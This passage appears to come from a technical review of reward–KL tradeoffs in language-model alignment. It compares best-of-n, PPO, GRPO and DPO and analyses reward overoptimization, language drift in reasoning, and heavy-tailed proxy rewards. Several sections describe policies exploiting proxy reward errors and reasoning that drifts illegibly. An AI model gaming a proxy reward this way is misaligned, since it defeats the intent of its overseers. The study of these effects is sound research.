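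Yang and colleagues prove that the KL of best-of-n from the tilted policy, divided by the number of tokens, goes to zero as responses get longer. They assume that the reference model draws every token independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum of per-token rewards. For responses of m tokens and a budget of δ nats per token, they set n = exp(mδ), which is about 400 for 300 tokens at 0.02 nats per token.

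This result is weaker than it may seem, because it divides the gap by m, and the total gap can keep growing. In the normal example, best-of-n's excess KL rises from 0.11 nats at n = 4 to 0.66 nats at n = 1,000, although it falls from 17% to 11% of the total KL. The example is close to the theorem's setting, because a sum of many independent token rewards is roughly normal.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and to rewards that add up local scores, such as a penalty for repetition. These assumptions are more realistic, but a learned reward model scores a response as a whole, which neither theorem covers.

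Mroueh gives a bound for finite n and bounded rewards, but it contains the factor exp(2M/λ), where M is the largest absolute reward. For rewards spread evenly between −1 and 1, the bound at n = 16 is about 10²⁰ nats. Numerical tests by Yang and colleagues are more informative. They generated random distributions with more than 1,000 outcomes and found that best-of-n was never more than 0.01 nats from the tilted policy, for n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, the gap stayed below 0.5 nats. Their reward is the logarithm of a randomly generated probability, and taking a logarithm compresses the highest values, so these tests probably didn't include heavy upper tails.

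### Sampling methods that get closer

Soft best-of-n fixes the problem in the three-response case by taking the size of the rewards into account. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that its distribution approaches the tilted policy at a rate of 1/n. For rewards between 0 and 1,

KL(π_λ ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ sinh(1/(2λ))² / n.

A λ of at least 0.62 is enough to keep this KL below 0.01 nats with 100 draws, and a λ of at least 0.27 is enough with 1,000. Smaller values of λ need far more draws, because the tilted policy then puts more weight on responses that the reference model rarely gives. The paper also proves that no faster rate is possible in general.

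The KL in this bound is averaged over the tilted policy's responses, the reverse of the KL in the shortfall identity, so the bound doesn't directly limit the loss on the penalized objective. By a separate theorem, soft best-of-n with λ = 0.27 and 1,000 draws has an expected reward at least 96% of the tilted policy's.

Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues propose, randomizes n instead. It runs best-of-n with n set to 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, this multiplies the probability of a response with reward u by (1 + μu) · exp(−μ(1−u)), which is close to an exponential tilt. They calculate that its KL is at most 0.007 nats above that of the tilted policy with the same reward. For ordinary best-of-2, the gap is 0.02 nats. Best-of-Poisson can also reach any KL, while best-of-n goes from 0 nats at n = 1 to 0.19 at n = 2,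 with nothing in between.

The figure of 0.007 depends on rewards being evenly spread. Khalaf and colleagues argue that this assumption loses little generality, because replacing scores with ranks makes any continuous reward evenly spread. But it also turns expected reward into win rate. Like best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson ignores the size of the rewards, and for large μ the two methods select almost the same way. Best-of-Poisson therefore has about the same shortfall in expected reward as best-of-n when scores are normal or heavy-tailed.

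### Dividing the KL between prompts

Most of these results concern a single prompt, while a reward–KL plot averages over many. A policy can therefore also fall short of the best reward for its average KL by diverging too much from the reference model on some prompts and too little on others.

Suppose a test set has two prompts with normally distributed rewards. The standard deviation is 1 on the first and 3 on the second, and the average KL may not exceed 2 nats. Using 2 nats on each prompt raises the reward by at most 2 and 6, an average of 4.0. The optimum instead uses the same λ for both, so that a small increase in KL would add the same reward on either prompt.

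| Way of spending | KL on each prompt | Gain on each prompt | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal KL | 2.0 and 2.0 | 2.0 and 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Equal λ (1.12) | 0.4 and 3.6 | 0.89 and 8.05 | 4.47 |

Without ties, best-of-n with a fixed n has the same KL on every prompt. Best-of-19 has a KL of 2.0 nats on both prompts and gains 3.69 on average, which is 82% of the optimum. On either prompt alone, it would reach 92% of the optimum. Choosing a larger n for prompts with widely spread rewards would recover some of the difference. For win rate, an equal KL on every prompt is best, because the tradeoff between win rate and KL is the same for every prompt when there are no ties.

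The procedure for estimating the curve accounts for this as long as it averages over prompts at a fixed λ. Averaging at a fixed KL would give the lower curve, with a gain of 4.0 in the example. The lower curve is the right one if the KL limit applies to each prompt separately, as in Yang and colleagues' definition. But PPO applies one penalty coefficient to all prompts, and its KL may well vary from prompt to prompt. A successful PPO run could therefore end up above a curve that assumes the same KL for every prompt.

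Using more KL on one prompt than the other is an improvement only if a point of reward means the same on both. If the reward model gives more extreme scores on some topics, the policy with the higher average reward will have drifted furthest from the reference model on those topics for no good reason.

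## Tracing the curves, and what comparisons of PPO, DPO and best-of-n found

Samples from the reference model are enough to estimate the best attainable curve, but PPO and DPO curves require training runs, often dozens. Researchers have to choose which settings to vary, which policies to plot and how to join the points, and these choices can change which method appears better.

### Which settings to sweep

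Some settings mostly move a policy along its method's curve, while others raise or lower the whole curve.

| Method | Settings that mainly change KL | Settings that mainly raise or lower the curve |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Penalty coefficient or target KL, training time | Learning rate, batch size, passes over each batch |
| GRPO | Penalty coefficient, training time | Learning rate, batch size, responses per prompt |
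| DPO | β, training time | Learning rate, batch size, source of the response pairs |
| Best-of-n | n | None |

The division is rough, since a higher learning rate usually also raises KL. But a sweep over the middle column alone gives the curve for only one learning rate, and a bad learning rate can greatly reduce the reward a method achieves. In one set of DPO runs by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, with β fixed at 0.01 and a batch size of 128, the highest reward gain was 1.69 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ and 0.52 at 10⁻⁶.

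Best-of-n needs no training, and one large batch of responses gives the whole curve. Suppose we draw N responses to a prompt and rank them by proxy reward, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest. If we then picked n of them at random, the response with rank i would be the best of those n with probability

C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With N = 4 and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Weighting the responses' scores by these probabilities gives an unbiased estimate of the best-of-n reward for every n up to N. It works for gold scores too, as long as the ranking uses the proxy. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind for both. At n = N, all the weight falls on a single response, so it's best to draw several times as many responses as the largest n on the plot.

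### Checkpoints and envelopes

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. It is a working policy with its own reward and KL, so it can count as a point on the curve. But ten checkpoints from one run are much weaker evidence than ten runs, because a lucky or unlucky run affects all its checkpoints.

Checkpoints saved at regular intervals cluster at low KL. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If such a run ends at 20 nats, the first five of ten evenly spaced checkpoints fall at 0.2, 0.8, 1.8, 3.2 and 5 nats, and the other five are spread over the remaining 15. Plotting against the square root of KL spaces them evenly.

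An envelope shows, at each KL, the highest reward that any policy from a method's many runs reached at that KL or less. It is useful for showing what a method can do when tuned well, but drawing each run separately is better for showing what a typical run will do. An envelope also never falls as KL increases, so it hides overoptimization. Plots of gold reward should therefore show the individual curves, or their average at each KL.

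When the vertical axis is expected reward, any point on the straight line between two points is also attainable. If a system answers each query with one of two policies, chosen by a coin flip, its expected reward is halfway between theirs and its KL is at most halfway. In the three-response example, a coin flip between the reference model and "always C" earns 1.35 at 0.38 nats, below the halfway KL of 0.81. A dip between two measured points therefore doesn't limit what a developer could deploy. Filling in such dips requires keeping two models, though, so a fair plot does it for every method or for none.

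### Seeds and the best run

Two training runs that differ only in random seed end with different rewards and KLs. Averaging their final points mixes policies with different KLs, so it's better to read each run's reward at the same set of KL values and average the rewards at each value.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran PPO and GRPO with five seeds each on a summarization task and a safety task, and reported the area under each run's reward–KL curve. On summarization, the areas ranged from 1.7 to 2.4 for PPO and from 1.3 to 2.0 for GRPO. PPO had the larger area for every seed on both tasks, even though GRPO reached the higher maximum reward in the paper's main sweeps.

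The areas don't show that PPO is better, because a run that drifts further covers more of the KL axis and so gains area. Areas can be compared fairly only over a range of KL that both methods cover. The summarization runs probably drifted further than the main plot shows. That plot ends at 7.96 nats, and PPO's largest gain within that range was 0.214, so the area there couldn't exceed 1.7, but four of the five PPO areas are larger than that.

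Picking the best run by its score on the test prompts makes a method look better than it is, and an envelope repeats this selection at every KL. If 18 runs are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best will score, on average, 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. For a win rate near 50% over 256 prompts, one standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so the chosen run will look almost 6 points better than it is.

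Choosing the settings on one set of prompts and plotting the results on another corrects this bias. Retraining the chosen configuration with new seeds also removes the luck of a single run. Each method should get a similar number of runs, because the bias grows with that number. Best-of-n has no training settings to choose, so this selection favours only the trained methods.

### A KL penalty as early stopping

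Sweeping the penalty coefficient takes a lot of compute because each value needs a new training run. Gao and colleagues tested the penalty's effect by training 1.2-billion-parameter policies at several penalty strengths against a proxy reward model of the same size. KL kept rising without a penalty but eventually levelled off under the stronger penalties.

The gold reward depended only on the KL a policy had reached. A run with a KL penalty followed the same gold curve as a run without one but leveled off at a lower KL, so the penalty acted like early stopping.

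The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but not the gold reward, so it widened the gap between the two, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero in all their other PPO experiments. In their set-up, the checkpoints of a single unpenalized run would be enough to trace the gold curve, but they would understate the proxy reward that PPO can reach at a given KL.

I would not rely on this result in a new set-up without testing it.

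Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings, and the finding may be sensitive to them. They also don't know why PPO's built-in limit on each update seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

### DPO against PPO on film reviews

In the film-review experiment from the 2023 DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-2-large, a small language model, to continue openings of two to eight tokens. A classifier of positive sentiment served as the true reward. They fine-tuned the model on real reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and formed all six pairs from each set of four. In each pair, they treated the continuation with the higher classifier score as the preferred one.

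DPO trained on these 150,000 pairs. One version of PPO used a reward model learned from the same pairs. Two others used the classifier itself, one with a public library's settings and one with normalized rewards and further tuning. The 22 runs also included two simpler methods. DPO's frontier was above PPO's even when PPO used the true reward.

That last result points to a problem with PPO's training procedure, which includes its settings and stopping point. Errors in a learned reward model can't explain the result, because PPO was using the true reward. The objective can't explain it either, because a policy with more reward at the same KL also scores higher on the objective that PPO maximizes. Network size can't either, because DPO found its better policies with the same GPT-2-large. DPO did so even though it wasn't trained toward the exact optimum for this plot, since its labels recorded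 which review scored higher but not by how much.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that PPO's updates may be too noisy because its value model can be hard to train. They didn't isolate this cause, so the poor results of these runs don't establish that PPO must perform poorly.

If a classifier scores most reviews near 0 or 1, the best attainable curve flattens early. For an opening that the reference model continues positively one time in ten, a policy needs a KL of only log 10, or 2.3 nats, to continue it positively every time. PPO's lowest KL target was 3 nats, so the most informative part of the frontier was probably at KLs that PPO only passed through early in training.

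The plot did not include best-of-n, which might have done very well here. If half of the reference model's continuations were positive, best-of-4 would give a positive one 94% of the time at a KL of just 0.46 nats. Rafailov and colleagues included best-of-n only in their win-rate tests on summarization and dialogue. DPO's highest win rate on summarization was above best-of-n's, and on dialogue DPO did about as well as best-of-128 or better. They plotted these win rates against sampling temperature rather than KL, so the tests don't show which method has the higher win rate at the same KL.

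### Online against offline training

PPO and DPO differ in many ways. Tang and colleagues isolated one difference, the source of the training responses, by using the same loss function online and offline. The loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), takes the same difference between log-ratios as DPO but pulls it towards a fixed target. In the online version, the learned preference model labelled pairs of responses that the current policy had just generated.

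They ran both versions on four datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from a public chatbot-comparison site. Win rates for both rose and then fell as KL increased. Online training had the higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at equal KL. The peaks differed more for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two.

The online method used one fixed configuration, while the offline results pooled runs with three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths, or up to 18 combinations. Pooling gave the offline method more chances to produce a high point, which biases the comparison against the online method's reported advantage. But the fixed configuration came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on summarization. The helpfulness result is more convincing because the online method did clearly better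 there without any tuning for that dataset.

Each KL estimate used one response to each of 256 prompts. If the log-ratios varied as much as in the GPT-2 experiment by Amini and colleagues, the standard error would be about 0.2 nats. That could obscure small differences, but it is unlikely to explain a consistent lead on four datasets.

Tang and colleagues then looked for the cause:

- **Variety of responses.** They saved everything the online method had generated, shuffled it, and trained offline on the result. This barely helped, except on the chatbot-comparison data, where it closed much of the gap. In the original order, the same data reproduced the online run, and a little shuffling did no harm.
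- **Quality of responses.** They trained offline on pairs written by the final online policies and labelled by the gold model. The resulting policies were only slightly better than the reference model.
- **Closeness to the starting model.** Offline training improved when the pairs came from a distribution close to the policy's starting point.

These tests suggest that a model learns most from responses it is currently likely to write. Excellent responses from a different policy are less useful, because comparing them gives little information about the mistakes the model makes now.

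### Three offline losses

Offline methods also need a sweep over training time. In a 2024 paper on overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues traced curves for DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC. All three losses depend on the product of β and the difference in log-ratios that DPO uses. DPO's loss keeps falling as this product grows. SLiC's loss is zero once the product reaches 1, so training stops increasing the product. IPO's loss is lowest when the product is 1 and rises beyond that.

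They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 labelled pairs. They tried seven values of β for each loss and model size, for a total of 63 runs. One set of plots shows only the final policies, and another adds four earlier checkpoints from each run. GPT-4 win rates rise and then fall in both sets.

Runs that allowed more drift often peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse as KL kept rising, so a plot of final policies would miss the best ones from those runs. The smallest model drifted much further than the larger ones under the same settings and had lower win rates. IPO was less prone to overoptimization than DPO and generally ended at a lower KL for the same β, so a comparison at equal β would not be at equal KL.

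To draw a smooth curve through the points, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO's gold reward:

d · (a − b log d), where d = √KL.

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to the data, and the curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but about the same as that of a quadratic in √KL, so the data support a rise and a fall without favouring this formula. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, so sampling error alone was about 3 percentage points.

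Adding a length penalty, because DPO tends to make responses longer, changed the frontier but didn't prevent overoptimization. At low KL, training with the penalty did worse than standard training. In a smaller check with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, DPO and SLiC showed similar overoptimization on dialogue.

### Trained policies against the best attainable curve

Monteiro Paes and colleagues plotted PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-n alongside an estimate of the best attainable curve. For summarization, they used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and Reddit posts. For safety, they used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They ran best-of-n with n up to 10,000 and estimated its KL using Beirami and colleagues' estimator.

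They trained 13 to 18 models for each method and task. The table gives the largest reward gain within the plotted KL range, and that gain as a share of the estimated maximum.

| Method | Summarization, up to 7.96 nats | Safety, up to 9.14 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Best attainable (estimated) | 0.387 | 2.764 |
| Best-of-n | 0.385 (99%) | 2.722 (98%) |
| GRPO | 0.282 (73%) | 2.117 (77%) |
| PPO | 0.214 (55%) | 2.084 (75%) |
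| DPO | 0.218 (56%) | 1.690 (61%) |

On the frontier plots, best-of-n was on or near the estimated limit at every KL, and the three trained methods were well below it.

The 98% and 99% figures for best-of-n are weaker evidence than they seem. The estimated limit also comes from 10,000 responses per prompt, so its right-hand end is essentially the reward of best-of-10,000, and the two maxima had to be close. The middle of the curve is better evidence, because estimates from 1,000 and 10,000 responses nearly coincided there and best-of-n was still close to the limit.

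The trained methods' shortfall doesn't depend on that estimate, because they were also below best-of-n itself. Choosing the best run from each sweep should also have made them look better. But the table doesn't compare the methods at equal KL. Some runs levelled off before the end of the range, so a low maximum can mean either that a policy stopped drifting early or that it gained little for its drift.

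The exact size of the shortfall is uncertain for PPO and DPO. The two highest PPO runs on summarization were so noisy that Monteiro Paes and colleagues left them off the main plot, and the next highest gained only 0.187. DPO's best run on safety used the lowest β and learning rate they tried, and its best run on summarization used the highest of each. Results were still improving towards these edges of the sweep, so a wider sweep might well have found a better DPO policy.

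DPO slightly outscored PPO on summarization, even though PPO had trained on the plotted reward and DPO had not. As with the film reviews, this suggests PPO had trouble optimizing a reward it had direct access to.

### Why the trained policies fell short

Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer two possible explanations but leave testing them to future work. One is that the trained methods use too few responses to each prompt. At the right-hand end of the plot, best-of-n chooses from 10,000 responses to a prompt, while most GRPO runs compared 4 to 16 at a time.

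Their own sweeps give some evidence against this. On safety, raising the number of GRPO responses from 16 to 64, with the other listed settings unchanged, raised the maximum gain from 2.066 to 2.083. On summarization, going from 8 to 16 lowered it from 0.276 to 0.273. Two safety runs with identical listed settings reached 2.104 and 1.909, a much larger difference than either change produced. More responses may still help at numbers far above 64, but these sweeps show no sign of it in the range they cover.

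The other explanation is poor reward calibration. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite *InfAlign*, by Balashankar and colleagues (2025), as showing that calibration can close the gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Calibration here means replacing each response's reward score with the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower.

On a plot of the original reward, calibration can't raise the limit, because the tilted policy for the original scores is already optimal. A perfectly trained policy would lose a little reward from calibration, and for normally distributed rewards it would perform about as well as best-of-n. Calibration could still make training easier in practice, since it puts every prompt's scores on the same scale and removes extreme values. The trained methods reach 55% to 77% of the maximum, so this benefit could easily outweigh the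 loss. On a win-rate plot, calibration would help even a perfect optimizer, because it makes the training target match the vertical axis. An improvement in win rate would therefore not show that calibration fixes the shortfall in expected reward.

A third possible explanation, unrelated to the optimizer, is that a trained policy has to apply what it learned from other prompts, while best-of-n scores candidate answers to the very prompt it is answering. The best attainable curve also assumes a policy fitted perfectly to each prompt, which a network with limited capacity may not be able to represent. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the gap as a structural limitation of these reinforcement learning methods, but some of it may come from having to put the improvement into the model's weights. Measuring the gap separately on training prompts and new prompts would help distinguish these explanations.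 If the gap were much smaller on the training prompts, generalization would be a large part of the problem.

### Why DPO beat PPO but online training beat offline

DPO is offline and PPO is online, so the 2023 and 2024 results seem to conflict, but the experiments differed in almost everything else.

| | Film reviews (2023) | Online against offline (2024) | Summarization and safety (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
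| Vertical axis | True reward from a classifier | Win rate judged by a gold model | Reward that PPO and GRPO optimized |
| Offline training pairs | Sampled from the reference model | Existing datasets with new labels | Existing preference datasets |
| Loss | Different for DPO and PPO | Same for both | Different for each method |
| Tuning | Four KL settings each for DPO and PPO | One online configuration, up to 18 offline | 13 to 18 runs per method and task |
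| Result | DPO above PPO | Online above offline | Best-of-n highest, then GRPO |

The source of the pairs probably explains part of the difference. In the film-review experiment, the reference model generated all of DPO's training pairs, so DPO began with comparisons between responses its policy was likely to generate. Tang and colleagues found that such data improves offline training, but their main comparison used existing datasets, which put the offline method at a greater disadvantage.

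The losses explain another part. Tang and colleagues' online method used the same simple loss as their offline one, with no value model to train. More can go wrong with PPO, and its shortfall with the true reward suggests that it was poorly optimized. Fresh responses can generally help without making up for poor optimization in a PPO run.

The 2026 results fit this reading. GRPO is also online but has no learned value model, and it reached a higher maximum than DPO on both tasks. PPO beat DPO clearly on safety but not on summarization, and its results depended heavily on the settings. On safety, the maximum gain ranged from 0.92 to 2.08 across the PPO runs, compared with 1.89 to 2.12 for GRPO. A comparison based on only a few PPO runs could therefore easily put DPO ahead.

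## Judging whether equal KL means equal optimization pressure

All of these comparisons match policies by KL, but equal KL often doesn't mean equal optimization pressure when the training methods differ. If one policy earns more reward than another at 5 nats, the two may not have undergone the same amount of optimization.

### The case for KL as a common measure

Online training uses more compute than offline training, so Tang and colleagues wanted a common budget for comparing the two. They chose KL instead of compute, arguing that KL measures drift from the reference model in the same way for every algorithm and setting. Other papers go further. Coste and colleagues use KL as the "degree of optimization" for both PPO and best-of-n, and Aouad and colleagues describe a limit on KL as a limit on optimization pressure.

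KL limits how much reward any policy can gain. For normally distributed rewards, the limit is σ√(2 · KL). For somewhat heavier tails, Mroueh gives a looser limit that adds a multiple of KL. Under either condition, a policy with very low KL can't have selected strongly for the reward.

KL is also defined for all three methods, because each produces a policy that can be compared with the reference model. By contrast, best-of-n has no training steps, PPO has no n, and DPO has no proxy score of the usual kind.

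KL behaves consistently within a single method. Gao and colleagues used PPO to tune policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy reward model. The larger policy drifted less in the same number of steps, but the gold reward of both policies peaked at almost the same KL. KL therefore predicted the start of overoptimization better than training time did.

A low KL rules out strong selection for reward, but a policy can also reach a high KL by drifting in ways that have nothing to do with reward. Treating KL as a common measure of optimization pressure assumes that every method gains about the same amount of reward for a given KL.

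### What happened with PPO and best-of-n

Gao and colleagues fitted a separate formula to the gold reward of each method. With d = √KL, the formulas are

best-of-n: d · (α − βd)

PPO: d · (α − β log d)

Both formulas give the gain over the initial policy, with a separate α and β for each method. Overoptimization sets in sooner when β is larger. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between α and the slope of the proxy reward as the part of the selection that acted on noise.

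| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward peaks at d = | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain has disappeared | 4 times the peak KL | 7.4 times the peak KL |

The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, though for PPO a single α fitted every size. Since log 1 is zero, the fitted PPO curves all have the same gold reward at 1 nat, and the quality of the proxy affects the gold reward beyond that point.

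Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n formula more rigorously than the PPO formula. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the new results matched the prediction. For PPO, they fitted the formula to the lower part of curves they had already measured and checked how well it matched the rest. The PPO formula also has an infinite slope at zero KL, which is unrealistic. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the formula then extrapolates much worse.

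PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. The best-of-n KLs are upper bounds, so the true difference is at least as large as the measured one. Lambert also notes that PPO typically uses much more KL than best-of-n.

Single questions don't follow the smooth average curve for best-of-n, and the gold model's scores are sometimes odd. One question in the experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 (1.4 nats), the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". At n = 100 (3.6 nats), it was an answer about a tornado, whose proxy score was almost four times as high but whose gold score was below zero. At n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge.

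When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of against KL, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward. In this experiment, the proxy score therefore matches optimization pressure more closely than KL does, though not perfectly.

Their intuitive explanation is that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, while each PPO step starts from the result of the previous one. This explains why PPO's KL accumulates quickly, but not why PPO gets less reward per nat of KL. By Bai and colleagues' account of small policy changes, KL would also grow quadratically for a policy moving steadily in a useful direction. The explanation works only if some of PPO's movement had little effect on the reward.

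In their discussion, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, and a small, well-targeted change can have a large effect while adding little KL.

They also used the PPO formula to predict the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh data during a run. With k rounds of equal length, the formula adds βd log k to the final gold reward. At the KL where a single round would peak, four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test it. If it is roughly right, two PPO policies at the same KL can differ greatly in how much harm the optimization has done.

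### Splitting KL into two parts

The chain rule for KL makes the idea of unrewarded drift precise. Drawing a response is equivalent to drawing a reward first and then drawing one of the responses that have that reward. With π(r) for the tuned policy's probability of earning reward r, the rule gives

KL = KL between the two reward distributions + Σ_r π(r) · KL( π(· | r) ‖ π_ref(· | r) ).

The KL between the reward distributions (reward KL) reflects changes in how often the policy earns each reward. The sum (same-reward KL) reflects changes in which response the policy gives among those with equal rewards. Same-reward KL does not affect the average reward or any other property of the reward distribution.

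Best-of-n with random tie-breaking and the tilted policy both have zero same-reward KL, because they preserve the reference model's relative probabilities among responses with equal reward.

When a network is trained, an update that makes one good response more likely also changes the probabilities of many other responses that share its wording, format or tone. Some of these changes don't increase the reward, and a KL penalty favors undoing them. Most of the PPO runs by Gao and colleagues had no KL penalty, and the reward alone doesn't favor undoing these changes.

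This may be why the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If so, even two PPO runs with the same KL can have been under different optimization pressure. But a policy optimized more strongly for the proxy should usually have a different gold reward too, and they measured no difference, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

### A habit that costs 6.9 nats

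Suppose the reference model opens one response in 1,000 with a particular phrase that is unrelated to the reward. A tuned policy that always opens with the phrase, and otherwise continues as the reference model would, has a KL of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, but gains no reward. Best-of-n reaches the same KL at n of about 2,700, where it gains about 3.5 standard deviations of reward if rewards are normally distributed.

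When a policy has both the habit and some real selection for reward, the KL from each adds up. If the total is 10 nats, 6.9 come from the phrase and the other 3.1 correspond to best-of-60. A reader who took the total as a measure of optimization pressure would compare the policy with best-of-60,000.

Trained policies do pick up such habits. For example, Raychev and colleagues' story-writing policy learned a stock opening line. But that line may have raised the judge's scores, so some of the KL it added may have increased the reward.

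Same-reward KL can also build up without any obvious habit. If the reference model chooses evenly between two synonyms and the tuned policy prefers one of them 70% of the time, each choice adds 0.08 nats. Forty such independent choices in a response add 3.3 nats, as much as best-of-73 sampling, and a reader might not notice them.

Ties are rare when the score comes from a learned reward model. Each score identifies a single response, so same-reward KL is zero for every policy, and even the KL from the useless phrase counts as reward KL. Sorting responses into narrow reward bands avoids this problem. The chain rule still holds exactly, with "same band" in place of "same reward", and the KL within bands measures how much the policy has drifted among responses with nearly equal rewards.

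Reward KL doesn't always raise the average reward either. In the three-response example, all three rewards differ, so the lopsided shift's extra 0.12 nats are all reward KL. This extra KL changes the shape of the reward distribution without raising its average.

When rewards are normally distributed, best-of-n wastes only a little KL in this way and the tilted policy wastes none, so equal KL is a fairly good sign of equal pressure between the two. Aouad and colleagues tested these two kinds of policy. Their use of the term "optimization pressure" is reasonable in that setting, but it doesn't follow that the same KL means the same pressure for PPO or DPO.

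### Right-or-wrong rewards and drifting language

For a right-or-wrong reward, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the split with three terms. One comes from the change in the probability of a correct answer, one from drift among correct responses and one from drift among incorrect responses. The paper averages over the reference model's responses. In the direction used for reward–KL plots, with q as the tuned policy's success rate, the split is

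KL = KL from the change in success rate + q · (KL among correct responses) + (1−q) · (KL among incorrect responses).

On the maths problem that the reference model solves 25% of the time, raising the success rate to 99% takes 1.32 nats of KL. Suppose a trained policy has the same 99% success rate but writes all its correct solutions in a style that the reference model uses for only one correct solution in 20. The style adds 0.99 × log 20, or 2.97 nats, without making the policy more accurate. The total is then 4.29 nats, of which the style accounts for more than two thirds, and it is about three times the highest KL that best-of-n can reach on this problem.

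Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study a related setting in which models write out their reasoning before answering and earn reward only for the final answer. They prove that the reasoning can drift arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the expected reward.

Their measure of drift averages over human text and compares the model with human language, not with its own reference model. In the direction used for reward–KL plots, drift is finite if responses have a maximum length and the reference model gives every possible response some probability, but it could still reach hundreds of nats. The theorem also shows only what the reward allows, not what training does.

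The experiments are more informative about actual training. On tasks that the starting model couldn't do, reinforcement learning caused more language drift than supervised fine-tuning. Separate runs from the same model on the same data also developed different language. If high reward had required one particular way of writing, the runs should have ended up alike, so at least some of the drift was probably arbitrary.

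Strange text may still be useful, however. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which models performed considerably worse when the illegible parts of their reasoning were removed. Text that looks odd to a person therefore doesn't necessarily belong to same-reward KL.

### Large proxy gains at a tiny KL

Unrewarded drift makes KL overstate the optimization pressure on a policy, but in theory KL can also understate it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the usual limit on reward gain at a given KL doesn't exist if the reference model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

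The proof constructs the policy as follows:

1. Pick a very high reward t.
2. Raise the probability of getting a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c, and lower all other probabilities slightly to make room.
3. Each of the favoured responses is worth at least t, so together they add roughly c or more to the average reward.
4. The KL is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P), where P is the reference model's probability of a reward above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks towards zero as t increases.

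Suppose rewards start at 1 and exceed t with probability 1/t³. Their average is 1.5 and their standard deviation is 0.87. Setting c = 10 gives the following results.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t, reference model | Share above t, tuned policy | KL (nats) | Gain in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 14.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15.0 |
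| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15.0 |

If the rewards were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a gain of 15 would take at least 150 nats.

Kwa and colleagues show that a language model can in principle implement this policy, because the reward depends only on the finished text. The policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model but very rarely gives a response with an enormous score. If those scores are errors and the gold reward has light tails, the gain in gold reward goes to zero along with the KL. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although in this limit the policy is about as good as the reference model.

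The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. In the second row of the table, a training program that samples from something close to the reference model would need about a billion responses to get one with a reward above 1,000. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that KL and reward would both keep growing. Capping the reward also prevents the problem. Real rewards always have some maximum because the number of possible responses is finite, so in practice the problem depends on whether rewards look heavy-tailed over the range that a policy can reach.

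Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found little sign of heavy tails. One model's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 short responses from a 7-billion-parameter chat model, though its results on random strings of tokens were less clear. They also used an automated search to look for token sequences with very high scores. The best sequence scored only 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.02 points of reward.

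That is the opposite of a large gain at a small KL, but the search covered only two models and a tiny part of the possible texts. The risk seems greater for rewards that come from outside a network. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent rewarded for its profit, since financial returns are known to have heavy tails. Two such agents with equal KLs could have been under very different optimization pressure.

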